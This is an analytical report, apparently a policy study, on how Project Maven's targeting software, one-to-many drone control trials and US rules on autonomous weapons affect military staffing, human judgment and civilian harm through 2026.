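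Object detection directly affects only the video analysts on a combat line. If it let the Air Force halve their number, the line would shrink by 7 or 8 per cent, about three times the reduction from halving the pilots in mission control. The line would still need its maintainers, aircrew, signals analysts and most of its leadership. People would still have to work out who was in a video, what they were doing and whether an attack would be lawful.

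An attack during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, shows how much that judgment matters. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, reports that the software detected a vehicle near the compound that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The software was right that there was a vehicle, but object detection could not establish whether its passengers were a threat.

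Newer software also does some of the interpretation. According to CSIS, language models can look for patterns in thousands of detections, suggest what an enemy intends and propose courses of action. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from object detection. Together, these gains would make targeting fifty times faster, though the figures come from the official's remark rather than a measurement.

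### Twenty people and two thousand

Project Maven's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which combines these detections with other intelligence on one map. A user can select a possible target, compare the aircraft or missiles available to attack it, order the strike and watch the result. The most widely quoted evidence of its effect on staffing is that about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

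The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. CSIS quotes the passage in full and adds no evidence, so the two count as one source.

The 20 people belonged to the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, narrowing them down to lawful ones, ranking them and assigning them to firing units. They began with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which software searched satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

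Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The comparison has no footnote, so it probably came from the interviews. Probasco writes that the corps showed it could "match the performance" of the 2003 cell, but does not define performance. The study does not report the number of targets, the error rate or the time spent reviewing each target for either group. It is about how the Army managed to develop the software, and Probasco deliberately left out details of how the system works in operations. The comparison is therefore reasonable background for that account, but weak evidence about how many people careful targeting requires.

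The two headcounts may not cover the same work either. The corps had 20 people "in its targeting cell", while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000, a phrase that could include staff elsewhere who gathered and sorted information. The corps also had outside help from at least 21 software companies, which took part in developing the system. Its job was easier in one respect, because an exercise range has no civilian traffic.

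Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* said that the 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload", which is a stronger claim than Probasco's wording supports. A small cell could be as fast as a large one while handling far fewer targets.

Part of the saving is plausible, because software can take over the work of gathering and moving data without anyone looking less carefully at a target. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

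But Cukor's figures do not explain the whole reduction from 2,000 people to 20. If the 2,000 spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, that was the full-time work of 60 people, three times as many as the corps had. Even without paperwork, the 20 would have had to analyse faster, analyse less or handle fewer targets. Cukor's percentages were probably not exact, so the calculation shows only that eliminating paperwork may not be enough to make the reduction possible.

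Army leaders also hoped that the system would let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 did all the work, it could spend 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision. If a single commander had to approve them all, he or she would have 3.6 seconds for each. Several commanders could share the decisions, but then the Army would need more than one small cell.

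### More users and more targets

The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the system and a related network for managing battles.

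These totals are a poor measure of the number of analysts because they count everyone with an account, even a supply clerk who checks no targets. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

The software is also changing. Anthropic's Claude had provided the system's language-model functions, but the company fell out with the Pentagon over contract terms, including limits on the model's use in fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move its classified work to other models. Anyone who had measured how often users caught Claude's mistakes would have to repeat the test with its replacement.

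American forces used the system in the war with Iran and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. If the same number of people handled ten times as many targets, the number of people per target would fall by 90 per cent without anyone losing a job. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026) that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

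There is little public evidence on how long people reviewed each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that humans would always make the final decisions, but that AI could turn processes lasting hours or days "into seconds", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He did not say how long the human decisions took. Judging a satellite image in seconds may be harmful, even though retrieving one that quickly is not.

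The pace of the strikes does not settle the matter. Stanley said that American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Fewer than 30 people working 12-hour shifts could spend an hour checking each target, and a large headquarters could easily provide that many. The same checks would have required more than 80 people on the first day, though staff must have prepared many of those targets before the war. A cell of 20 would have had about 14 minutes of working time per target that day for finding, planning and checking.

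The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* adds that the United States may not be recording which strikes used AI. Without such records, nobody can compare the error rate of AI-assisted strikes with that of others. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. Harm there reportedly rose, but the number of strikes Maven assisted is still secret, so the rise can't be attributed to the software.

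### The people who check

Neither Probasco nor CSIS gives a count of analysts before and after Maven. The best-documented staff cuts were instead among specialists in preventing civilian harm. Michigan Public (2026) reports that these specialists helped commanders verify that targets were military and draw up "no strike" lists of places such as schools, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut their teams by 90 per cent. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that Central Command's civilian casualty team went from ten people to one. American forces were hitting hundreds of targets a day, so one person could examine only a small fraction of the strikes.

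The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General confirmed much of this in May 2026 in its *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026). The department had stopped funding the programme's data platform and lost or reassigned many of its staff. Stars and Stripes (2026) quotes the report as warning that the department might therefore not be complying with a policy on civilian harm that federal law requires. These cuts reduced supervision, but there is no sign that Hegseth made them because software could do the work.

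On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 deaths, including scores of young children. US investigators believed American forces were probably responsible, but the military had not officially accepted responsibility by September.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on what went wrong. The official target database listed the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Common Dreams cites a CNN report that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated information in the target list.

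Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed human error. They suggested that reviewers who had the old information and did not compare new satellite images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. An extra reviewer might have approved the same entry too, though a specialist in civilian harm who checked the site against a current map might not have. It is impossible to know whether the missing staff would have looked at this building.

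The case is also an argument for better software. An analyst had already noticed the change, and a working link between two databases could have brought the analyst's note to the people choosing targets. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts want software to compare intelligence automatically with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review.

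That person may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism. By 2017, the year Maven began, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

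## The return of one-to-many control, 2018 to 2026

While Project Maven's developers automated part of the analysts' work, the Air Force and its suppliers returned to the pilots' work. The Air Force had retired the Predator in 2018 without making it routine for one pilot to fly four of them. The next year, General Atomics demonstrated a similar arrangement with the Reaper. By 2026 the Pentagon's plans for large drones, drones that accompany fighters and small drones launched from containers all included having one person control several vehicles. Nearly all of this was still limited to trials and contracts.

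### What had changed since 2006

Automatic take-off and landing has removed the need for pilots at the airfield. In July 2023 student crews in New Mexico launched, flew and landed two Reapers in North Dakota entirely by satellite link, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Software can also carry out a whole task. For example, an operator can move the circle that an aircraft is flying and leave the software to work out the turns. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) describes how DARPA would divide the work in air combat. A person may choose the strategy, targets and weapons, while the aircraft handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. Such commands raise the fan-out for flying, but not for checking targets.

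Control stations are becoming lighter too. Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, who then led Air Force Special Operations Command, said in 2023 that the Reaper's basic set-up had not changed since the 1990s. His command wanted to replace the fixed stations with a government-owned system. Givens writes in *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise* that crews could use it to fly different types of aircraft from their home base, a city or the back of an AC-130 gunship. Fewer people would have to deploy, and one crew could control a mix of aircraft without moving between cockpits.

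### Several Reapers and one crew

On 28 August 2019, General Atomics flew its own Reapers to demonstrate a system that let one pilot control several of them with a simplified screen and a light hand controller. Host reports that the company intended the system for transit and routine surveillance, the same quiet phases Air Force planners had chosen in 2009. Attacks still required a dedicated crew.

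The company also demonstrated Metis, a web page where troops could request surveillance much as they would order a car by phone, follow the request's progress, and receive the results. Metis may have been as useful as the new controls. McGrogan and Schneider had traced the sharpest peaks in a pilot's workload to messages, and troops who can see when their video will arrive have less reason to ask the pilot.

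The Air Force held its own trial four years later, on 6 December 2023. One pilot and one sensor operator from the 27th Special Operations Wing, at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico, controlled three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes. The Air Force used ordinary control stations for take-off and landing. Major Lindsay Scott, who was in charge of developing autonomy for the command, said that the crew moved the circles the aircraft were flying, changed altitude and worked the sensors to mimic a typical surveillance mission. She did not mention a real or simulated strike.

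The trial's half hour of planned manoeuvres tested the handover and the controls reasonably well. It was a poor test of how much two people can supervise, because it was designed to be quiet. In McGrogan and Schneider's simulation, a pilot could manage three aircraft only while every mission stayed quiet.

The 2023 crew was also smaller, with two people controlling three Reapers, while the earlier system had five people controlling four Predators. When the sensor operator studied the video from one Reaper, neither crew member could give the other two aircraft their full attention.

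Six days later the wing launched two small Altius-600 drones from a Reaper in flight. It added a third crew member to control them, so three people controlled three aircraft.

An official Air Force photo caption described the flight of 6 December as the "first attempt" to operate several remote aircraft from one point, but the 15th Reconnaissance Squadron had done so in combat in 2006. The mistake suggests that the service had largely forgotten the earlier system.

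### The special operations programme in 2026

Both December flights were part of a programme called the Adaptive Airborne Enterprise. Its five phases are lighter control stations, several Reapers per crew, several types of drone per crew, formations controlled from mobile sites, and new units that combine drones with ground, cyber and space operators. The Reaper would become a "mothership" for smaller drones. According to Defense One (2023), Bauernfeind wanted to reduce the number of people controlling a swarm to one, and expected the swarms to carry out surveillance and perhaps strikes.

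He complained that it took over 150 people to keep up a single Reaper line. "That doesn't seem too unmanned to me," he told reporters. Sharing crews would remove few of them. A line has ten pilots and ten sensor operators in mission control. If every crew always flew three aircraft, a line would need about seven of these 20 people, which would save 13 of the 150, or 9 per cent. That is three times the saving from halving the pilots in the 2009 plan. Half of the 9 per cent comes from sharing sensor operators, which the earlier planners had not proposed.

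In 2026 the programme was buying equipment. US Special Operations Command asked for $75.8 million for its Reapers in fiscal 2027, up from $24.9 million the year before, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SOCOM Cuts Back on Skyraider, Wants 100 Small Drones*. Nearly $48 million of this would buy 103 small drones, 16 pods to carry them and five ground interfaces for working with them. The budget documents describe the 93 lightest drones as surveillance aircraft, although the Altius-600, one candidate, can also serve as a weapon. They do not make clear how many drones would fly with each Reaper. The request works out to about 21 drones per interface, but this is not a reliable guide to the number per operator, since some of the drones are probably spares or replacements.

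Reaper crews saw a great deal of combat that year. *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the MVP of Epic Fury* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress that unmanned aircraft were perhaps "the most valuable player" in the campaign against Iran. In *Opening Statement*, Conley told senators that special operations crews had destroyed hundreds of targets, and credited "crews applying ingenuity". There is no public sign that these crews routinely flew more than one Reaper at a time. In September 2026 the Air Force still described having one operator control several aircraft as an advance it hoped to get from the Reaper's successor.

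### A cheaper successor to the Reaper

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies in July 2026 to propose such an aircraft. Its *Massed Modular Aircraft* (2026) said that expensive aircraft had become unsustainable against cheap air defences, and that the United States should accept some losses and deploy larger numbers of less expensive aircraft.

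The notice lists "a one-to-many operator-to-UAS control ratio" (UAS means unmanned aircraft system) among its secondary attributes and gives no number. Low cost, payload, range and compatibility with other systems come first. The office also said that many of the attributes were open to compromise, so a company could offer a cheap aircraft with a modest control system and still have a chance of winning.

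The Air Force expects to buy at least 180 of the aircraft for about $10 million each, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). A Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million, but that price includes sensors and weapons, and the $10 million does not. After the losses over Iran, the Secretary of the Air Force told officials to move faster than the original plan to have 20 aircraft ready in fiscal 2031.

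Lieutenant General Niemi, the officer in charge of modernisation, wants one operator to be able to fly several of these new aircraft (MMA), including different designs, with a common interface. The interface would be "more like mouse clicks and keyboard as opposed to stick and throttle", he said in Breaking Defense's *After 'concerning' losses, Air Force pushes to replace Reaper faster* (2026). He also referred to "whatever an MMA operator ends up looking like", so the service seems not to have decided who will do the job or how many aircraft each person will have.

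### Drones that accompany fighters

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones that will fly with crewed fighters and take direction from the fighters' pilots. They could carry missiles, sensors or jammers. *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), by Jennifer DiMascio of the Congressional Research Service, traces the early plan for 1,000 drones to an assumption of two for each of about 500 advanced fighters.

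Other estimates are higher. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, used a planning number of up to five, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Examining 'Trade Space' for Number of CCAs*. The remaining figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'*.

| Who gave the figure | Date | Drones per fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force planners | 2023 | 2 |
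| Frank Kendall | From 2022 | Up to 5 |
| Mitchell Institute | 2022 | 6 or 7 |
| Major General Joseph Kunkel, Air Force | January 2025 | "Bigger than we thought"; exact number secret |
| Jim Taiclet, head of Lockheed Martin | January 2025 | Up to 8 |

Kunkel, then in charge of designing the future force, based his remark on tests and simulations. He said fairly simple software had cut the pilots' workload enough for them to use more drones, but he gave no measurements. Taiclet was describing what a pilot can control from an F-35, which his company makes, and neither man was describing an ordinary mission.

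These ratios also don't count the fighter. A pilot who directs two drones is responsible for three aircraft, and could die if they neglect the one they are flying. The limits that researchers found for drone pilots on the ground therefore don't apply to fighter pilots.

Cost may limit the number of drones per fighter before pilots' attention does. For 500 fighters, raising the number from two to eight would increase the fleet from 1,000 drones to 4,000. At the target price of $20 million per drone that Niemi gave in September 2026, the total cost would rise from $20 billion to $80 billion.

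So far, the tests have been much smaller. In February 2026 an F-22 flew with one stand-in drone (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Coming Soon*). In April airmen from an experimental unit, rather than test pilots or engineers, flew one of the two prototypes from Edwards Air Force Base in California (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*). In June the Air Force awarded production contracts (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). In July a prototype fired a missile at a digital target, and the Air Force stressed that a person still oversaw the weapon's release. The Air Force plans to have the drones in operation by the end of the decade.

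The U.S. Air Force expects its largest staffing savings among ground personnel. Its *DAF begins ground testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* predicted that the fleet would need "substantially lower" numbers of airmen than other weapons. The service chose Beale Air Force Base in California for a unit that will keep drones ready to deploy but seldom fly them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse'*, a spokesperson said that the personnel requirement was an order of magnitude lower and that the unit would not follow the model of "more aircraft equals more personnel".

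This is plausible, because pilots can practise on simulators and an aircraft that stays in its hangar needs little maintenance. CSIS had named the same conditions for unmanned aircraft to save labour. The saving does not depend on how many drones each pilot directs, and it is still a forecast. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will Unmanned Collaborative Combat Aircraft Mean Airmen Need New AFSCs?* reports that in 2024 the general in charge of Air Force planning called the manpower side of the programme a work in progress. Two years later the Air Force was still trying to find out, through an exercise at Creech, how small teams could run the drones without the staff of a fighter squadron, according to Air Data News' *US Air Force tests how small teams will operate*.

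### Small drones in the US Army

Small drones cost far less than any of these aircraft, so their supply is much less of a constraint, but soldiers with time to use them are scarce.

The Army's 25th Infantry Division tested how many drones its units could handle, including during exercises in the Philippines. Colonel Dave Lamborn, who commanded one of its brigades, concluded that there was "certainly an upper level of useful number of devices" (Seck, 2025, *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*). A squad already had to control its fire teams, maintain its weapons and shoot well, so Lamborn wanted no unit smaller than a platoon, which has about three dozen soldiers, to have drones. That would also reduce the number of batteries and charging stations, which had been hard to supply in the jungle.

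His limit is different from the one researchers measured in control rooms. A brigade in another division, the 101st Airborne, had 300 to 400 drones and could have up to 5,000 soldiers, which at full size is one drone for every 12 to 17 people. Its problem was carrying the drones and their batteries, not supervising many drones at once. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh, the division's deputy commander, said the choice was whether a soldier should carry a mortar or a drone, and whether a helicopter should bring ammunition or batteries. Software that let one soldier fly ten drones would not reduce that load. McIntosh hoped that better technology would eventually make the number of drones a unit could use "unlimited".

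The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, which began in 2025, set a deadline of fiscal 2026 for giving every squad small attack drones that fly into their targets. By September 2026 the Army had enough drones but too few soldiers trained to fly them, according to Halldale Group's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* (2026). Units had accepted 12,080 drones from the programme's first round. Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the programme for the Army, wanted soldiers to learn to deal with jamming as routinely as they read a map.

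A surplus of drones gives the Army a reason to look for easier controls, either to shorten training or to let each trained soldier launch several drones together. The surplus does not by itself increase the number of drones each operator controls at once, because a soldier with 20 attack drones in a crate may still fly them one at a time.

In February 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked for containers that could store, launch, recover and refit large numbers of drones. It complained that the "1:1 operator-to-aircraft model limits deployment speed and scale" and exposed operators to unnecessary risk, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Hunt For Container Launchers Packed With Drones Kicked-Off By Pentagon*. Ideally, no more than two people would run each container. The office did not specify how many drones a container should hold, or whether the same two people would supervise them in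 flight. It wanted the system to have one mode in which a person approves decisions and another in which a person watches and can step in.

### Ukraine's shortage of soldiers

Ukraine has a more urgent reason to get more out of each person. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units often had only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised soldiers, and some had as few as 30 per cent. In some sectors no more than 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front, or about one person for every 400 to 800 metres. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, said in January 2026 that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and around 2 million men were avoiding mobilisation. Analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000 people.

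Ukraine has responded to the shortage by replacing infantry with drones, ground robots, sensors and mines. Livingstone adds that this was also a deliberate strategy for fighting a much larger enemy. The machines still need people to fly, drive, repair and recharge them. Moving a soldier from a trench to a drone team makes him safer and perhaps more effective, but it doesn't give the army an extra soldier unless the team can do more with the same number of people.

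Some Ukrainian units have tried that. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that one unit was using software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, to attack Russian positions with small groups of drones, usually three. An officer said that an attack took three people instead of nine. Only one of the three was the drone operator, so each operator went from controlling one drone to three, and the team went from three people per drone to one. The report covers a single unit, but that unit was using the software in combat, so it is better evidence of practice than the American trials with Reapers.

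### The Pentagon's new drone organisations

In the summer of 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved most of the Pentagon's drone programmes into one new office, whose director reports to the deputy secretary. According to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026), the office covers small drones, unmanned boats, ground robots, defences against drones, and the AI and swarming software that guides them. The largest programmes, including Collaborative Combat Aircraft, stayed with the services. The new office will therefore oversee the software that lets a soldier control a swarm of small drones, while the Air Force decides how many large drones a fighter pilot directs.

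On 30 September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. It would have some of the powers of a military service, and Congress would have to authorise it. The planning team, Project Agincourt, is named after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army.

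The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set their deadlines in a one-page memo on 30 November. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), they were to send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. They were then to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027. West and Strasiser wrote that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

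The memo's career fields matter most for staffing. Units that now have more drones than trained operators could gain specialists who stay in the job, as the Air Force did with its separate career field for drone pilots. None of the memo's milestones concerns how many vehicles one person may control.

Budget documents are no more specific, and the sums in them do not show whether the Pentagon was planning for three drones per operator or 30. The special operations request gives the number of drones, pods and interfaces but not the number of people who will use them. For fiscal 2026 the Air Force identified $804 million for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the House Armed Services Committee asked for a briefing on the controls that their operators would use.

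### Why officials want it

Officials have given several reasons for these programmes, and only some of them are reasons to give each operator more vehicles.

| Motive | Official | Words | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | West and Strasiser | "winning the cost exchange" | Autonomous Warfare Command |
| Scarce people | Bauernfeind | "That doesn't seem too unmanned to me" | Staff needed for a Reaper line |
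| Jamming | Scott | "contested and denied spaces" | Special operations drones |
| Mass | Niemi | "greater mass" | The Reaper's successor |

When officials discuss cost, they mostly mean the price of the aircraft and of the missiles an enemy uses to shoot them down. The Defense Innovation Unit hopes that cheap aircraft will make an adversary "burn through expensive anti-aircraft missiles". Officials have hardly mentioned pay and pensions, which worried the Defense Science Board in 2012, when discussing the new programmes.

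Jamming is a reason to let a drone do more without its operator, or to put the operator closer to it. The Reaper's successor should be able to taxi, take off and land even if an enemy blocks its main data links. Kunkel argued a drone was less likely to lose contact with a person "in an airplane that's next to this thing". He said fully autonomous drones would "not be compliant with the American way of war". His argument would apply equally if each fighter had only one drone.

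Officials cite mass most often as the motive, and it leads most directly to one-to-many control. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force shapes requirements for a new era of uncrewed airpower*, Niemi said that future wars would demand greater mass and the ability to absorb losses. Wilsbach also spoke of mass when the service ordered its first accompanying drones.

The timing supports the officials' account. The Air Force did without multi-aircraft control during its pilot shortage but was working hard on it by the time it said it had enough crews, so a shortage of pilots for existing patrols cannot explain that effort.

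Flying many aircraft at once could, however, create a new shortage of pilots. If each ordinary patrol takes four aircraft, 180 of the Reaper's successors would support 45 patrols. Those would need 450 pilots at the minimum crew ratio, fewer than the 1,320 the Air Force had in 2019. But the Defense Innovation Unit wants to overwhelm enemy defences with large groups of aircraft. Keeping 100 in the air for a day would take 800 three-hour turns at the controls with one pilot per aircraft, or 200 with one pilot for every four.

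## What the rules on human control say about staffing, 2012 to 2026

American policy on autonomous weapons sets no limit on how many armed aircraft one person may control. The main document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also sets no minimum number of people per weapon or minimum time for a decision to fire. It affects staffing only indirectly, through its requirements for design, training and approval.

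### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule requires the services to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "operator", "target selection" and "state transition matrix", but not this phrase. Some flexibility is reasonable because a ship's crew facing incoming missiles has seconds to act, while a Reaper crew watching a house may have all day. But if a service cut a team from five people to two, nobody could use the wording to prove that two were too few.

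The rule is also about design, so a service can buy a weapon with excellent controls and then leave the operator too busy to use them. A separate clause requires users to act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, but it also sets no staffing number.

The Pentagon's directive calls for measurable standards for machines. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomy and "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. Those requirements could include a limit on the operator's workload, but the directive never mentions workload.

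### Weapons that an operator supervises

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the Pentagon's senior review. Their software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. An operator who approves each target after 15 seconds still makes that decision, and can handle 20 times as many targets as one who checks each for five minutes. A service can therefore give each operator many more vehicles without bringing the weapon under stricter rules.

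Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from senior review too. They may defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and since 2023 they may also defend remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. They may target only equipment, not people. The exemption makes sense for defence, because a ship and its crew could be lost while the weapon waits for a person. But operators have the least time in these situations. Patriot crews, for example, had about 15 seconds to veto a target. One person might be able to supervise the defences of one ship but not those of a dozen drones under attack at once. The general rules on testing and training still apply to these weapons, but none addresses that difference.

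The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft or systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes the Reapers that contractors fly on surveillance missions and most of an exploitation team's work. An analyst is not an "operator", which the directive defines as someone who operates a platform or weapon. Cutting a combat line's 30 video analysts to three would not directly breach any clause, although the pilot would then have much less information to judge by.

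### Training, displays and approval

Each service must certify that it has trained its operators to exercise appropriate judgment, but the directive does not specify how many hours of training they need or how recent it must be. A certificate from an initial course would not reveal a later lack of practice like the one at Creech in 2014. The services must also review their training periodically, and those reviews might reveal it.

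The displays must be "readily understandable to trained operators", report the system's status and make clear which actions are left to the operator. A screen could meet all these requirements and still work well for five vehicles but badly for 15, as happened in the *FleetScape* experiment.

The approval process offers the best chance of limiting the number of vehicles per operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the weapon enters service. At the second review, they verify that tests have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow appropriate human judgment. Commanders must then use the weapon in a way consistent with its testing, training and approval. If each operator controlled four aircraft in the tests, a commander who assigned 40 to each would be departing from the basis for the weapon's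 approval.

An approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. However, a change in the number of operators alone does not require one. If two people supervise eight aircraft and the service removes one of the people, the number of aircraft per operator doubles. The weapon must be monitored for changes in "use" that could contribute to failures, so somebody may notice, but the directive does not require a new approval.

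The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the duty to design for human judgment still applies.

The public cannot tell whether any approval includes a limit on vehicles per operator. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had been through the senior review (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had.

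### The revision of 2023 and the argument over definitions

The 2023 revision of the directive gave officials a clearer procedure for deciding whether a weapon needed a review, but it still did not specify how many people should supervise the weapon. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, gained a flowchart and created a working group to advise on reviews, but it imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch also found no radical change and called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

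The 2023 version was still the basis for debate in the summer of 2026, and GlobalSpec, a supplier of technical standards, lists nothing newer in its document history. LawAI, which studies law and artificial intelligence, counts a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable provisions of Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions. In June 2026, Senator Adam Schiff proposed a broader definition in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Pentagon's definition covers weapons that can select *and* engage targets by themselves, whereas Schiff's covers those that can identify, select *or* engage them.

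That one word affects staffing. A drone that identifies possible targets by itself and then waits for a person to choose one is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's rules and needs no senior review. It could be autonomous under Schiff's bill, although the bill also lists identifying targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the two categories overlap. The distinction matters less under the bill because, with some exceptions, weapons in both categories would need approval if they use AI to recommend or engage targets. Senior officials would then review many more one-to-many systems, but they would still have no numerical limit on vehicles per operator to apply.

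### The bills of June 2026

Schiff's bill would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. This commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, and must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". At the Iran war's pace of about 340 targets a day, one commander who personally judged them all in a 12-hour shift would have about two minutes for each. The bill would avoid this time pressure by letting a commander answer for a whole class of engagements together, but then nobody would have to look at each one.

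The bill has a firmer rule for lost communications. An unmanned weapon that loses contact could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Of all these provisions, this one ties firing most closely to the presence of a person, and it would stop a service from counting a drone as supervised when nobody could reach it. The 2012 directive had a similar clause for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, but the Pentagon dropped it in 2023.

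The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly, tries to define human control in more detail. Commanders or operators must be able to understand the context in which a weapon operates, supervise it and stop it. But the weapon needs to allow supervision only "when appropriate given system design", and the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A company that designed a drone to attack beyond radio range could argue that supervision was not appropriate for that drone.

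Kelly's bill would do more to produce evidence about staffing than to regulate it:

- The Pentagon would regularly test whether operators could still identify targets and assess threats by hand.
- Weapons would keep records of what operators did. If these included times, an investigator could work out how long each approval took.
- Operators could report inadequate displays or controls without fear of reprisal.
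- The Pentagon's testing office would publish benchmarks for the performance of people and machines working together, within 18 months of the bill becoming law.

The bill would also create an office to prevent and respond to civilian harm, after Hegseth's cuts to the teams that did this work. It specifies that a senior official would run the office but sets no minimum staff, so a one-person office might satisfy the text.

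### What the Senate committee approved

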